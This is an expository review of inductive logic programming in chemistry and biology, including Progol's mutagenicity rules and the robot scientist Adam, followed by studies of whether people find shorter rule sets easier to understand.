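QUANTA, a commercial program for modelling molecules, generated 12,203 facts about atoms and bonds, including their type numbers. For example, the first atom of compound d2 is a carbon of type 22 with a partial charge of 0.067, and a bond of type 7, the kind found in benzene rings, connects it to the second atom. In a second round, the researchers added Prolog definitions of basic concepts such as the nitro group, the methyl group and the benzene ring.

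King and colleagues print one of the rules that Progol learned about the 188 compounds in the chemists' equation:

```
inactive(A) :-
    atm(A,C,c,10,D), logp(A,B), lteq(B,2.070).
```

Under one learned rule, a compound is not mutagenic if it contains an aliphatic carbon atom (one outside any aromatic ring) and its hydrophobicity is at most 2.07. The rule is short, but it encodes "aliphatic" only as the number 10, so a chemist needs QUANTA's list of atom types to read it.

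The learned rules were about as accurate as the best of the other methods. For the two drug problems, the table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when a method puts the drugs in exactly the right order and around 0 when the order is random. For the mutagens, it gives the share of compounds withheld from training that a method classified correctly.

| | Learned rules | Regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
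|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 antibiotics (rank correlation) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.50 | – |
| 186 triazines (rank correlation) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.53 | – |
| 188 mutagens in the equation | 88% | 89% | 88% | 89% |
| 42 mutagens left out of it | 83% | 67% | 83% | 69% |

None of the differences for the drugs is statistically significant. For the 42 leftover compounds, regression and the neural network did no better than calling every compound inactive, which is right 69% of the time. Progol and the decision tree both did better, with the same score.

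That tie is useful because both results are short enough to read in seconds. The decision tree that King and colleagues obtained has a single test, which classifies a compound as active if its hydrophobicity is below 1.195. Progol's theory is a single clause describing part of a molecule, a five-membered aromatic ring with a conjugated double bond beside it. Both are easy to understand in the sense that anyone can apply them, but only the clause gives a chemist a structure to think about. Srinivasan and colleagues suggested a mechanism in which the double bond stabilises the ring, giving the compound more time to reach its target in the cell.

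They called the structure a new "structural alert", the chemists' term for a fragment that warns of a hazard. Muggleton reports that experts in the field also judged it to be new, but doesn't name them or explain how they decided. By their judgment, the rule passes the test of novelty, and the proposed mechanism shows that chemists could explain it in their own terms. But the rule lacks independent evidence. The researchers thought of the mechanism after seeing the rule, which came from 42 compounds, only 13 of them active. The rule classified about 35 compounds correctly, compared with 29 for calling them all inactive. Chemists would have learned much more from testing a few new compounds with and without the fragment.

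Debnath and colleagues had written that the deviant group of five acenthrylenes "cries out for further investigation". Progol also placed all five in a class of compounds that have an orbital energy of at most −1.145 and at least one five-membered ring. Srinivasan and colleagues call this an explanation. It is better than a flag that means only "one of these five", because it applies to other compounds and so could turn out to be wrong. But it doesn't explain why a low orbital energy and a five-membered ring should together make a compound less active, which is what the chemists had wanted to know.

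### Protein folds and the shapes of drugs

A protein is a chain that folds up into a particular shape, largely out of coiled stretches called helices and flatter ones called strands. In the late 1990s biologists knew about 300 overall shapes, or folds, and half of all known proteins had one of the 20 commonest. Marcel Turcotte, Muggleton and Michael Sternberg used Progol to learn rules for those 20. The background predicates described features such as the length of a helix and its position along the chain. One rule, put into Prolog with simplified names, is roughly this:

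```
fold(four_helical_bundle,P) :-
    helix(P,H1), long(H1),
    position(P,H1,N), N >= 1, N =< 3,
    next(P,H1,H2), helix(P,H2).
```

According to a rule learned by Progol, a protein is a "four-helical up-and-down bundle" if one of its first three segments is a long helix and another helix follows it. A biologist can read this rule without help, but it doesn't fully describe the fold, because it mentions only two of the four helices. Like ID3 with its chess questions, Progol keeps the conditions that separate the examples, and two helices near the start of the chain were apparently enough to tell these proteins from the others in the data.

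On proteins withheld from training, the rules were correct about 70% of the time on average. Muggleton does not compare this figure with any other method's. He reports that Sternberg, an expert on protein structure, considered many of the rules good characterisations of the folds, but Sternberg was also one of the three people who did the study.

Muggleton's account of work with the drug company Pfizer describes a stricter check. A pharmacophore is the three-dimensional arrangement of features that lets a drug attach to its target. In what Muggleton calls "blind tests", Progol recovered the known pharmacophores of ACE inhibitors, which lower blood pressure, and of an HIV drug. Because people already knew the answers, these tests could show that Progol's results were right, but not that it had found anything new.

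The same research may have produced a novel result. According to KDnuggets' *ILP program discovers new ways to deal with enzymes* (2001), which summarises an article in *New Scientist*, Ashwin Srinivasan's program found two solutions for ACE. One was already known, and apparently no scientist had ever considered the other. According to the summary, Srinivasan also credits ILP with new insights into the treatment of Alzheimer's disease. This evidence is anecdotal. It is a third-hand report of a researcher's opinion of his own program, and it mentions no experiment on the second solution.

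### What happened to the rules afterwards

If a rule teaches scientists something, it should show up in their later work, but there is little sign of this for the chemistry rules. King and colleagues wrote in 1995 that, after almost four years of research, ILP was still far from being a standard method in chemistry laboratories, although professional chemists with no background in machine learning had begun to take an interest. The clearest case of reuse that Muggleton describes was by a computer program. In 1998 his Oxford laboratory entered Progol in a competition to predict which chemicals cause cancer, and Progol used the mutagenicity rules it had learned earlier. It was the most accurate of the fully automatic entries in the first round.

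*New structural alerts for Ames mutagenicity discovered using emerging pattern mining techniques*, by Coquin, Canipa and colleagues, describes a stronger trace of machine-found patterns in chemists' work. The method, which was not ILP, searched Ames test data for combinations of features typical of mutagens and used them to group compounds. From those groups, the researchers wrote new structural alerts for Derek Nexus, an expert system that chemists use to predict toxicity.

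Later ILP work on drugs put less emphasis on people reading the rules. *Integrating logic-based machine learning and virtual screening to discover new drugs* (Reynolds and Sternberg, 2012) presents INDDEx, a system that learns logical rules linking parts of a molecule to its activity. A statistical method, the support vector machine, then gives each rule a numerical weight, so a chemist who wants to know why one molecule scored higher than another has to consider the weights as well as the rules. Reynolds and Sternberg say that the rules are easy to interpret and can guide a chemist's next steps. Their benchmark measured how well INDDEx could pick out active molecules hidden among decoys after training on two, four or eight known active ones, not how well chemists could interpret or use the rules.

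### Adam, the robot scientist

In all these projects the machine produced a rule and people had to test it. King and other colleagues set out to automate the testing too. Their robot scientist, Adam, studied the genetics of baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through cycles of forming hypotheses and running physical experiments.

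Adam's background knowledge was a logical description of yeast biology. Its hypotheses were much simpler than the clauses about drugs, since each proposed that a particular gene carries the instructions for a particular enzyme. In Prolog, a hypothesis of this kind is a single fact:

```
encodes(gene_a, enzyme_e).
```

Suppose biologists know that an enzyme in yeast converts one substance into another, but not which of two genes, A or B, encodes the enzyme. Together with the background knowledge, the hypothesis that A encodes it entails that a strain without A will lack the enzyme and grow poorly, unless the experimenter adds the missing substance to its food. The hypothesis that B encodes it entails that this strain will grow normally. Growing the strain therefore helps to decide between the hypotheses, whereas growing ordinary yeast does not, because both predict the same result for it.

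Adam reasoned this way in a loop. It chose experiments that would distinguish between the competing hypotheses, ran them with laboratory robots, interpreted the measurements, and revised the probability of each hypothesis before choosing again. In 2009 King and his team reported that they had repeated the key experiments by hand and confirmed Adam's conclusions.

By three of the four tests, this is a better case of insight than anything from the drug work. The links between genes and enzymes were new, any yeast biologist could understand them, and evidence gathered after the machine had formed its hypotheses supported them. The fourth test is what changed afterwards, and here King points mainly to later machines. The team's second robot, Eve, searched for drugs, and King traces today's self-driving laboratories back to it. But King is describing his own machines, and these later developments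 don't show whether Adam's findings influenced yeast biologists.

Adam depended heavily on people, who chose yeast, wrote the logical description of its biology, decided that hypotheses would link genes to enzymes, and built a laboratory that could run a certain kind of experiment. King says Adam's main limitation was its restriction to a narrow and highly structured field. Adam's results were also readable by design, because every hypothesis had to take the form "this gene encodes that enzyme".

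Researchers have since applied a similar approach to much larger descriptions of metabolism. In 2024, Lun Ai, Muggleton and colleagues described a system that represents a bacterium's metabolic network as a logic program and chooses experiments to find out how genes work together. It learned the interaction between a pair of genes from fewer experiments than a random choice would have needed, which matters because there are so many possible gene pairs. The result does not show whether biologists will learn anything they did not suspect from such a system.

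Many of the newer systems in King's review use language models and state their hypotheses in English. In Co-Scientist, for example, several AI agents propose, debate and rank ideas in biomedicine. English is easier to read than Prolog, but King argues that scientific knowledge belongs in formal languages, because ordinary sentences can be ambiguous or contradict one another without anyone noticing. He also warns that these systems can produce plausible-sounding hypotheses that have no experimental support. He would use the two approaches together, with neural networks for language and search, and logic for deduction and checking.

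### How much of the insight came from people?

The main objection to crediting ILP with discoveries is that experts chose the predicates and so supplied much of the insight before the machine started. The way these systems build clauses supports this objection. *Automated identification of protein-ligand interaction features using Inductive Logic Programming*, a study of how proteins bind to certain sugars, describes how one of them, Aleph, does this. Aleph picks a positive example and puts everything that the background knowledge implies about it into one very long clause. It then starts from the claim that every site on a protein binds the sugar, and repeatedly adds whichever condition from the long clause most improves the score. A rule therefore can't mention rings unless someone has supplied a predicate for them.

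Cropper, Dumančić and two co-authors acknowledge that reliance on hand-made background knowledge is a common criticism of the field. Predicate invention is a partial answer, but neither Progol nor Aleph can do it. King likewise says of science in general that a scientist can discover only what its language can represent.

In the antibiotics study the objection is strong. Chemists had already reduced each molecule to three positions and graded the groups that could go there, so they had made most of the decisions about where to look before the learning began. A table could have held much the same information as the study's rules, and Srinivasan and colleagues, including King, later conceded that the rules made little use of logic's ability to describe relations.

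The researchers designed the mutagenicity study to address a possible objection, raised in their introduction, that the background knowledge "gave" Progol the answer. They first provided only atoms and bonds, and Progol scored 82% on the 188 compounds, significantly below the other methods. Adding elementary concepts from textbook chemistry raised this to 88%, but made no difference to the score on the other 42 compounds. The atom and bond descriptions also contained expert knowledge, because QUANTA's 233 atom types already distinguish many kinds of carbon. The researchers also limited each clause to four literals (the statements that make it up), so the rules were short partly because of this limit.

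The usual reply is that the ingredients were old but the combination was new. King and colleagues report that an ordinary statistical method would have needed a table with 1,055,947 columns to consider everything Progol could express about the mutagens. Nearly all of those columns were for possible pairings of atom types. Debnath's team had picked four columns. The people who supplied predicates for atoms, bonds and rings had hardly supplied the structural alert, because the same predicates could be combined into an enormous number of clauses that nobody would want. For the mutagens, this seems a good answer to the question of who found the rule.

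But the large number of possible combinations is also a reason to doubt the structural alert. With only 42 compounds, some clause may fit well by luck, and a chemist may then think of a mechanism for it. Testing on withheld compounds guards against this to some extent, though 42 is a small sample. Because a computer can easily generate new combinations, evidence from outside the training data is more important. The structural alert lacked such evidence, whereas Adam's hypotheses had it, even though people had completely fixed their form.

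Sternberg's 1994 description of the division of labour fits most of these cases. People analyse the data and develop a way of representing it, the machine uses that representation to look for better rules, people interpret what it finds, and the cycle begins again. On this view, credit for an insight belongs to the whole cycle. In the case of the acenthrylenes, chemists noticed that five compounds were odd, and Progol found what they had in common. The chemists had not yet taken that result back to the laboratory.

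### Checking without reading

The theories in these studies were small enough for a person to read every clause, but models in biology can be much larger. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Structure-Function Relationship in Proteins* presents a model of about 20,000 if-then rules. Each rule's "if" part lists a minimal combination of local structures in a protein, and its "then" part gives the protein's likely functions, often several with different probabilities. A biologist can read any one rule and look for proteins that contradict it. Reading all of them would take weeks, and because the rules overlap, the reader would also have to work out what they imply together.

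A far more extreme example comes from mathematics, though it is a proof rather than a learned rule. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with the company's AI model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) appeared the next day and certified that the proof is correct. Experts had vetted the short formal statement, and programs confirmed that the 17 million lines prove exactly that statement. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all 175,187 files without an error, as does Sutherland (2026) in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.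 Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, points out that such checks establish that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. A 76,000-line version followed on 25 November, and Rubinstein checked that too. Rubinstein is also writing a guide for human readers, with help from AI models, but the 265-page draft of 22 November still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

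## Whether shorter rule sets are easier to understand, since 2011

Nobody could keep a model of 20,000 rules in mind, but most learned rule sets are much smaller. Researchers have usually assumed that the smaller of two rule sets is easier to understand. In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2018) quote Michael Pazzani's complaint from 2000 that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible. The assumption is still common. For example, in *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets*, Antony, Sankaran and colleagues (2026) treat having few, short rules as part of what makes a rule set interpretable.

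Since 2011, several groups have tested whether people find shorter rule sets easier to understand. They used propositional rules, in which each condition describes a property of a single case, such as "age is at least 50". Unlike the grandparent clauses, these rules have no variables linking one individual to another, so the results apply only partly to Prolog.

### Clauses, conditions and symbols

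The simplest measure of size is the number of clauses. Another is the number of conditions in each clause, which some researchers add up over the whole rule set. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) defines complexity as this total and caps both it and the length of each rule. Muggleton and colleagues use a finer measure, textual complexity, which counts every occurrence of a predicate symbol, function symbol or variable. The condition `father(X,Z)` adds three to the count, one for the predicate symbol and two for the variables.

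Suppose a learner has to define an ancestor exactly k generations back, using only "father" and "mother". Each clause has a head and k conditions, with three symbols in each, so a clause has 3(k + 1) symbols. Each generation can be linked to the next by a father or a mother, so the definition needs 2ᵏ clauses and 3(k + 1)2ᵏ symbols. If the learner invents a "parent" predicate, it can define the ancestor in one clause of 3(k + 1) symbols and "parent" in two clauses of six symbols each. The total is then three clauses and 3(k + 1) + 12 symbols.

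| Generations back (k) | Clauses, flat | Symbols, flat | Clauses, with "parent" | Symbols, with "parent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 3 | 21 |
| 3 | 8 | 96 | 3 | 24 |
| 5 | 32 | 576 | 3 | 30 |

Each extra generation more than doubles the length of the flat program but adds only three symbols to the program that uses the helper. For one generation, the helper makes the program longer, because its definition takes 12 symbols and it replaces almost nothing.

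The number of clauses doesn't reflect all of the growth, because with the helper it stays at three however far back the program goes. The number of symbols is a better measure of length, but not of how hard the program is to follow. The recursive ancestor program, written with "parent", has 27 symbols, only three more than the much easier great-grandparent program.

### Many clauses or long ones

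Fürnkranz and colleagues print two rule sets for recognising poisonous mushrooms, learned from the same data. Here is the opening rule of each, put into Prolog:

```
poisonous(M) :- odor(M,foul).

poisonous(M) :- veil_color(M,white), gill_spacing(M,close),
                bruises(M,no), ring_number(M,one),
                stalk_surface_above_ring(M,silky).
```

The foul-odour rule comes from a set of 11 rules with 13 conditions altogether, and the white-veil rule comes from a set of 7 rules with 35 conditions. Each set picks out 3,916 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones. Which set is shorter depends on whether one counts rules or conditions.

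Rule length and the number of rules also make different demands on a reader. A reader can show that a mushroom counts as poisonous by finding one rule whose conditions all hold, but longer rules have more conditions to check and more chances to miss one. Showing that the rules don't cover a mushroom means finding a failed condition in every rule, which takes longer when there are more rules. Long Prolog clauses also require the reader to keep track of the variables, which stand for four people in the great-grandparent clause.

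The earliest of the reader studies supports the usual assumption. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared three ways of presenting a credit-scoring model. People had to classify a case, say whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. Larger models led to less accurate, slower and less confident answers, although Fürnkranz and colleagues note that the link was weaker in parts of the study. People did best with decision tables in which each case matches exactly one entry. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, point out that all the participants were business students who had never used any of these formats, so the result may apply more to beginners than to experts.

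Piltaver and colleagues ran their own survey on decision trees with 3 to 11 leaves, the end points where a case is assigned to a class. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf amounts to one clause in a rule set, so the number of leaves corresponds to the number of clauses, and the depth of a leaf to the number of conditions in its clause. Of the 69 respondents, who included data-mining experts and students, 52 answered all 98 questions and the rest answered only those about classifying cases.

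Having to reach a deeper leaf slowed people down the most. When they classified cases, a deeper leaf significantly increased the time they took in 13 of 18 comparisons and their ratings of the question's difficulty in 16 of 18. Extra leaves also slowed them, but only when the question was not trivial. When they rated whole trees, however, they judged mainly by overall size. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves across 11 trees.

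Respondents' preferences depended on presentation and naming as well as size. On a scale from −3 to 3, they preferred a tree with 4 leaves to one with 10 by an average of 1.92 points. They preferred a tree drawn as a coloured diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31 points, although the survey had already accustomed them to the diagrams. They preferred meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54 points. A Prolog listing is plain text, and any invented predicates in it have meaningless names, so cutting the number of clauses may not be the most useful way to help its readers.

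### Exceptions and conflicts between rules

A rule that looks short can depend on others. In a decision list, the computer tries the rules in order and stops at the first that applies. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, give an example learned from medical records, which begins like this (the body mass index, BMI, is on a rescaled range):

- If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50, then lung cancer.
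- Else if the patient is at risk of depression, then depression.
- Else if the patient's BMI is at least 0.2 and the patient is at least 60, then diabetes.

The diabetes rule states two conditions, but it applies only to patients who match neither the lung cancer rule nor the depression rule, so a reader also has to check the four conditions in those rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore count its length as six. Every rule in the list is in effect an exception to all the rules below it, so inserting a new rule near the top may change what the later ones mean.

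Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed decision sets instead, whose rules have no "else" and can each be read separately. They tested them on 47 students in a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw either a decision set of 12 rules or a decision list of 11, both learned from the same medical data. The students answered ten questions about whether some facts about a patient were enough to be sure of a diagnosis, and for two others, they wrote a description of the patients with a certain disease.

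| | Decision set | Decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers to true-or-false questions | 97% | 82% |
| Average time per question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Correct written descriptions | 81% | 17% |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Average words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

The most common mistake with the list was ignoring the earlier rules. Some students also treated one diagnosis as evidence about another, for example by writing that a patient without lung cancer probably has depression.

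The models had almost the same number of rules, so that can't explain the difference. The list was probably shorter on the page. Its rules averaged 8.46 conditions, counting all the conditions above them. If the rules were roughly equal in length, each had about 1.4 printed conditions, compared with 3.17 in the decision set. The students seem to have understood the decision set, the longer text, better because they could read each rule on its own.

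The inventors of decision sets ran this test, and it left out a difficulty with them. Two rules with different predictions can apply to the same patient, so the system needs a tie-breaker, and if no rule applies it uses a default. In the experiments of Lakkaraju and colleagues, 14% to 22% of cases had either conflicting rules or no applicable rule. A student could write a correct description by explaining all the rules for a disease, without working out which rule takes precedence in a conflict. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) suggests that such conflicts are why earlier researchers did not work out formal explanations for decision sets. Trees avoid conflicts because each case follows a single path, but the path may contain any number of conditions that do not affect the prediction.

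Other systems let several rules apply and add up their contributions. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three such systems, RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS, on five datasets. Sometimes rules about the same features push a prediction in opposite directions, so neither rule alone gives the model's conclusion. Other rules use the same feature with different thresholds, so the prediction for a 70-year-old patient might include one contribution for being over 50 and another for being over 65. The more rules apply at once, the more a reviewer has to add up, even if each rule is readable. The paper analyzes only the models, so it identifies likely sources of trouble but doesn't measure how often readers get an answer wrong.

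### Chains of definitions

The "parent" predicate saves a lot of text, but the reader has to learn what it means and sometimes look it up. If its definition uses another new predicate, the reader has to look that up too. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, compared this extra effort with the effort of reading longer rule sets.

The researchers wrote decision sets by hand about the food preferences and medical treatment of aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Under one rule, an alien that is calm, or that is nodding in sunny weather, wants either spices or vegetables and grains together. With the rules still on the screen, participants had to work out a suitable recommendation, check one they were given, or say whether changing one fact about the alien would make a difference.

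Lage and colleagues ran three experiments, each once with recipes and once with medicines. The first varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of items in each conclusion (2 or 5). The second added 1, 3 or 5 intermediate concepts, which they call "cognitive chunks". Each concept either had a name, such as "parent", and a separate definition, or was written out in full wherever a rule needed it. The third varied how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules. The table gives the estimated increase in the time people took to answer correctly.

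| Change to the rule set | Medicines | Recipes |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more item in each conclusion | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more intermediate concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
| Defining the concepts separately by name | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

The results for intermediate concepts are significant in both settings, while the results for repetition are significant in neither. The results for length are significant only for recipes according to the paper's text, but only for medicines according to the p-values in its table.

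An extra concept therefore added about as much time as five or six extra rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, though. Lage and colleagues explain in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer account of the same study, that they made every intermediate concept necessary for the answer so that people could not skip any. Each extra concept thus added a step of reasoning, while people could mostly scan past extra rules. Read this way, the finding agrees with that of Piltaver and colleagues, since in both studies people slowed down most when they had more steps to go through.

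Lage and colleagues had expected named definitions to help, and they don't know why these made people slower. One possible reason is that people would rather work through one long line than jump between two short ones. The definitions also could save readers little work, because each name appeared only twice in the rules. In the great-grandparent program, "parent" appears three times in a single clause and makes seven other clauses unnecessary. Readers also already know what a parent is, whereas the concepts in the experiment's rules about aliens were new to them. The result is a reason to be careful about adding helper predicates, but it doesn't show that "parent" is a bad one.

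None of the changes to the rules had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and they think participants therefore handled any difficulty by taking longer instead of making more mistakes. In a pilot study, people who had to hurry made many more mistakes. The participants were also a select group, since only 367 of the 900 people recruited online remained in the analysis, mainly because the others failed the practice questions. For the general public, the more important finding may be that over half of those recruited could not reliably apply small rule sets after a short tutorial.

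In the pilot studies, speed and accuracy also depended on whether a rule was written as "if A, then B" or "B if A". Lage and colleagues chose to put the condition first, unlike Prolog, which puts the conclusion first.

### When people prefer the longer rule

In all these studies, the researchers could mark an answer right or wrong. The results can differ when people are asked which rule they find convincing. In 1993 Igor Kononenko reported that medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. They preferred explanations that listed all of a patient's features, sorted into those for and against the diagnosis. In 2011 Hiva Allahyari and Niklas Lavesson had students compare pairs of models. The students found larger models more understandable when the subject was labour, which they were expected to know about, but preferred smaller ones for contact lenses.

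Julius Stecher and colleagues, including Johannes Fürnkranz, came across longer rules by accident in 2014. A rule learner usually adds whichever condition excludes the most negative examples, and it can often stop after one or two. Stecher's group changed the scoring to give more weight to keeping the positive examples. The learner then added many mild conditions and produced rules like the one about white veils. A rule that mentions only a trunk is enough to tell elephants from other animals, but it leaves out that elephants are also large, heavy and grey. A person may want those details before believing that the rule describes elephants.

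Fürnkranz and colleagues tested whether people find longer rules more convincing. They showed participants 158 pairs of rules about mushrooms, the quality of life in cities, traffic accidents and films. The rules in each pair covered a similar number of cases but usually differed in length. In one pair, one rule used gill size, stalk surface, a single ring and brown spores to identify an edible mushroom, while the other used only smell. The researchers asked participants which rule seemed more plausible and told them not to check whether it was true.

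Across 1,002 judgments, people tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms (a rank correlation of 0.37 between extra length and preference) and about cities (0.20). The correlation was close to zero for rules about traffic and films. People did not significantly prefer shorter rules in any of the four areas.

Part of this preference for longer rules may come from a misunderstanding of "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party invites both groups, not just the people who belong to both. A person who reads a rule that way will think each added condition makes it cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer or the same number. Fürnkranz and colleagues repeated the test with extra screening questions to detect this mistake. The share of people who failed the screening rose from 13% to 44% for mushrooms and from 11% to 31% for cities. Among those who passed, the preference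 for longer rules disappeared for cities but fell only to 0.28 for mushrooms.

Another possible explanation is the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who had been a student activist, and found that 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but the added detail fits her description. Additional conditions might make a rule more convincing in the same way.

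Fürnkranz and colleagues call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, and more plausible if people are more likely to accept it. A rule can be easy to apply but implausible, such as the rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days and fall on even-numbered ones. Conversely, misreading "and" could lead a person to find the white-veil rule convincing but misapply it to a mushroom that has only two of the five features.

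Both outcomes matter in practice, since a doctor who finds a good rule unconvincing won't use it, and it is sometimes possible to achieve both. In 2003 Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač kept the short rule for making the decision and listed other typical features of the disease beside it. Medical experts found that this made the rule more plausible. Making rules convincing carries a risk, however. When Fürnkranz and colleagues told people how often each rule about films was right and how many films it covered, people favoured the rule with the higher success rate but ignored the number of films. Longer rules often fit a few cases very well, so readers may trust them on little evidence.

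*How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) also measured preference separately from understanding. Participants saw four versions of models for assessing loans and detecting fraud in online shopping. With every version, 92% to 100% of their answers about how a feature affected the prediction were correct. But people who worked in finance and risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments and a version based on points in 29%, whereas AI researchers chose the points version in 72% and the directional rule in 18%. Developers who pick the format they find clearest may not pick the one their users would choose.

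### Lipton, Rudin and the question of a limit

Zachary Lipton argued in 2016 that no model is understandable just because of its type. Lage and colleagues describe his strictest standard for transparency, simulatability, as requiring that a person be able to work through a model's calculations, from input to output, in a reasonable time. Lipton argued that, by this standard, a very long rule list or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a small neural network.

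The reader studies support the first part of his argument. The decision list in the Stanford test had only 11 rules, and few students could describe what it did. None of the studies included a neural network, so they don't settle that comparison. Lipton's standard can also hide the fact that a person working out a single answer by hand has to do all of a neural network's arithmetic but only has to follow one path through a tree. In the survey by Piltaver and colleagues, the length of that path mattered more than the size of the rest of the tree. A large tree may therefore be simple to use for one case but impossible to grasp as a whole.

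Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for decisions with serious consequences, people should use models that are interpretable by design rather than a black box explained by a second, simpler model. The second model cannot match the black box in every case, since it could then replace it, so it will sometimes be wrong about why the black box did something. Rudin also argued that when the data consist of meaningful features, interpretable models do not have to be less accurate. One of her examples, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences, predicts whether a person will be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score used in American courts.

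The Stanford work offers some evidence that readable models can also be accurate. Lakkaraju and colleagues scored models on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, and their decision sets came within four points of the best model on each of three problems. The best model was a combination of 50 trees on two of the problems and an older rule learner called CN2 on the third, which used medical data. On the medical data, dropping the requirement for concise decision sets closed most of the gap but more than doubled the average length of a rule. A readable model also lets people find mistakes. Lage and colleagues recall a system, built by Rich Caruana and others, that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. A hospital that relied on this prediction might have sent such patients home. By inspecting the model, the researchers discovered that these patients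 died less often because hospitals treated them more aggressively.

But the same Stanford test is evidence against assuming that a model is interpretable because it consists of rules. Only 17% of descriptions of the decision list were correct, and the list came from a method that Rudin had helped develop. Rudin's argument doesn't depend on this assumption, since she holds that what counts as interpretable varies by field. But the result does mean that someone who chooses a rule-based model for its clarity should test it on the people who will use it.

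None of these studies supports a fixed limit on the number of rules. The old rule of thumb of 7±2 clauses would predict trouble between 5 and 10 rules, but Lage and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in that range, and people took only about a second longer per rule. They tested just three sizes and fitted a straight line to the results, so they could have missed a sudden change. Huysmans and colleagues suggested that models stop being useful above some level of complexity. Lakkaraju and colleagues limited their system to 15 rules, but they chose that number themselves and did not get it from tests with readers.

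The nearest thing to a measured limit on explanation length comes from work on image recognition. According to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues recommended that an explanation contain at most 32 concepts. Their participants mostly preferred fewer than 16, and were most accurate with no more than 8. The limit therefore depends on whether it is based on what people will tolerate, what they prefer or what they can use correctly.

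In the tests by Lakkaraju, Piltaver, Lage and their colleagues, people could look at the rules or the tree while they answered. Muggleton and colleagues define comprehensibility more strictly, as how accurately people can apply a program after studying it briefly and "without further sight" of it. People who can easily use ten rules shown on a screen might not be able to remember them all.

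## The first tests of people using learned programs, 2016–2018

By 2016 no one had tested whether any system met Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires a system's rules to help people more than the examples alone do. Muggleton and colleagues blame this mainly on the lack of a measure of how well people understand symbolic concepts, so they began by defining one.

### A reading test for programs

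*How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, by Schmid, Zeller and colleagues, modelled its test on the reading comprehension tests used in primary schools. A child reads a short text and answers questions about it, some of which require inferring something the text doesn't state. The score is the share of correct answers. Understanding of a program can be tested the same way. Suppose students see the three-clause grandparent program with `p` in place of "grandparent" and `p1` in place of "parent", together with the facts that John is Mary's father and Mary is Harry's mother. They are then asked whether `p(john,harry)` is true. No single line gives the answer, but `p1` holds for John and Mary and for Mary and Harry, so `p` holds for John and Harry.

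The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S,P), is the average score of people from S on such a test when they work from memory after briefly studying P. The test cases should be a random sample of those to which P applies. The measure depends on S, so the same program can have a high comprehensibility for programmers and a low one for everyone else.

Schmid and colleagues defined three further quantities. Inspection time is how long people study a program, on average, before they apply it. Predicate recognition is how often they correctly name a predicate they have seen only under a meaningless label, such as giving the name "parent" to `p1`. Naming time is how long they study the program before giving a name. The researchers expected long inspection times to go with low scores, and long naming times with wrong names. If so, a system could treat hesitation, which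 is easy to measure, as a sign of confusion.

In *Inductive Programming*, a lecture on this work, Muggleton (2024) links it to Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of reasoning. According to Johnson-Laird, people understand a sentence by imagining the situations that would make it true, and they make mistakes when there are too many situations to keep in mind. "A and B" requires one such situation, "A or B but not both" requires two, and "not both A and B" requires three. When a predicate has several clauses, they are alternatives, so if the theory is right, people might make more mistakes with programs that have more clauses.

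### Four family programs

Schmid and colleagues first tried out their questions on 16 computer science students at Imperial College London, all with a strong background in Prolog. Thirteen answered everything correctly. About a third made notes on their papers, and some of these notes showed that the students had worked out what `p` and `p1` meant before answering, without being told to.

In April 2016, the researchers ran the main experiment with cognitive science students during a class at the University of Osnabrück. All had passed at least a one-semester Prolog course. Of the 87 who began, three did not finish, and the researchers excluded six who had answered "don't know" to more than half of the questions, which left 78.

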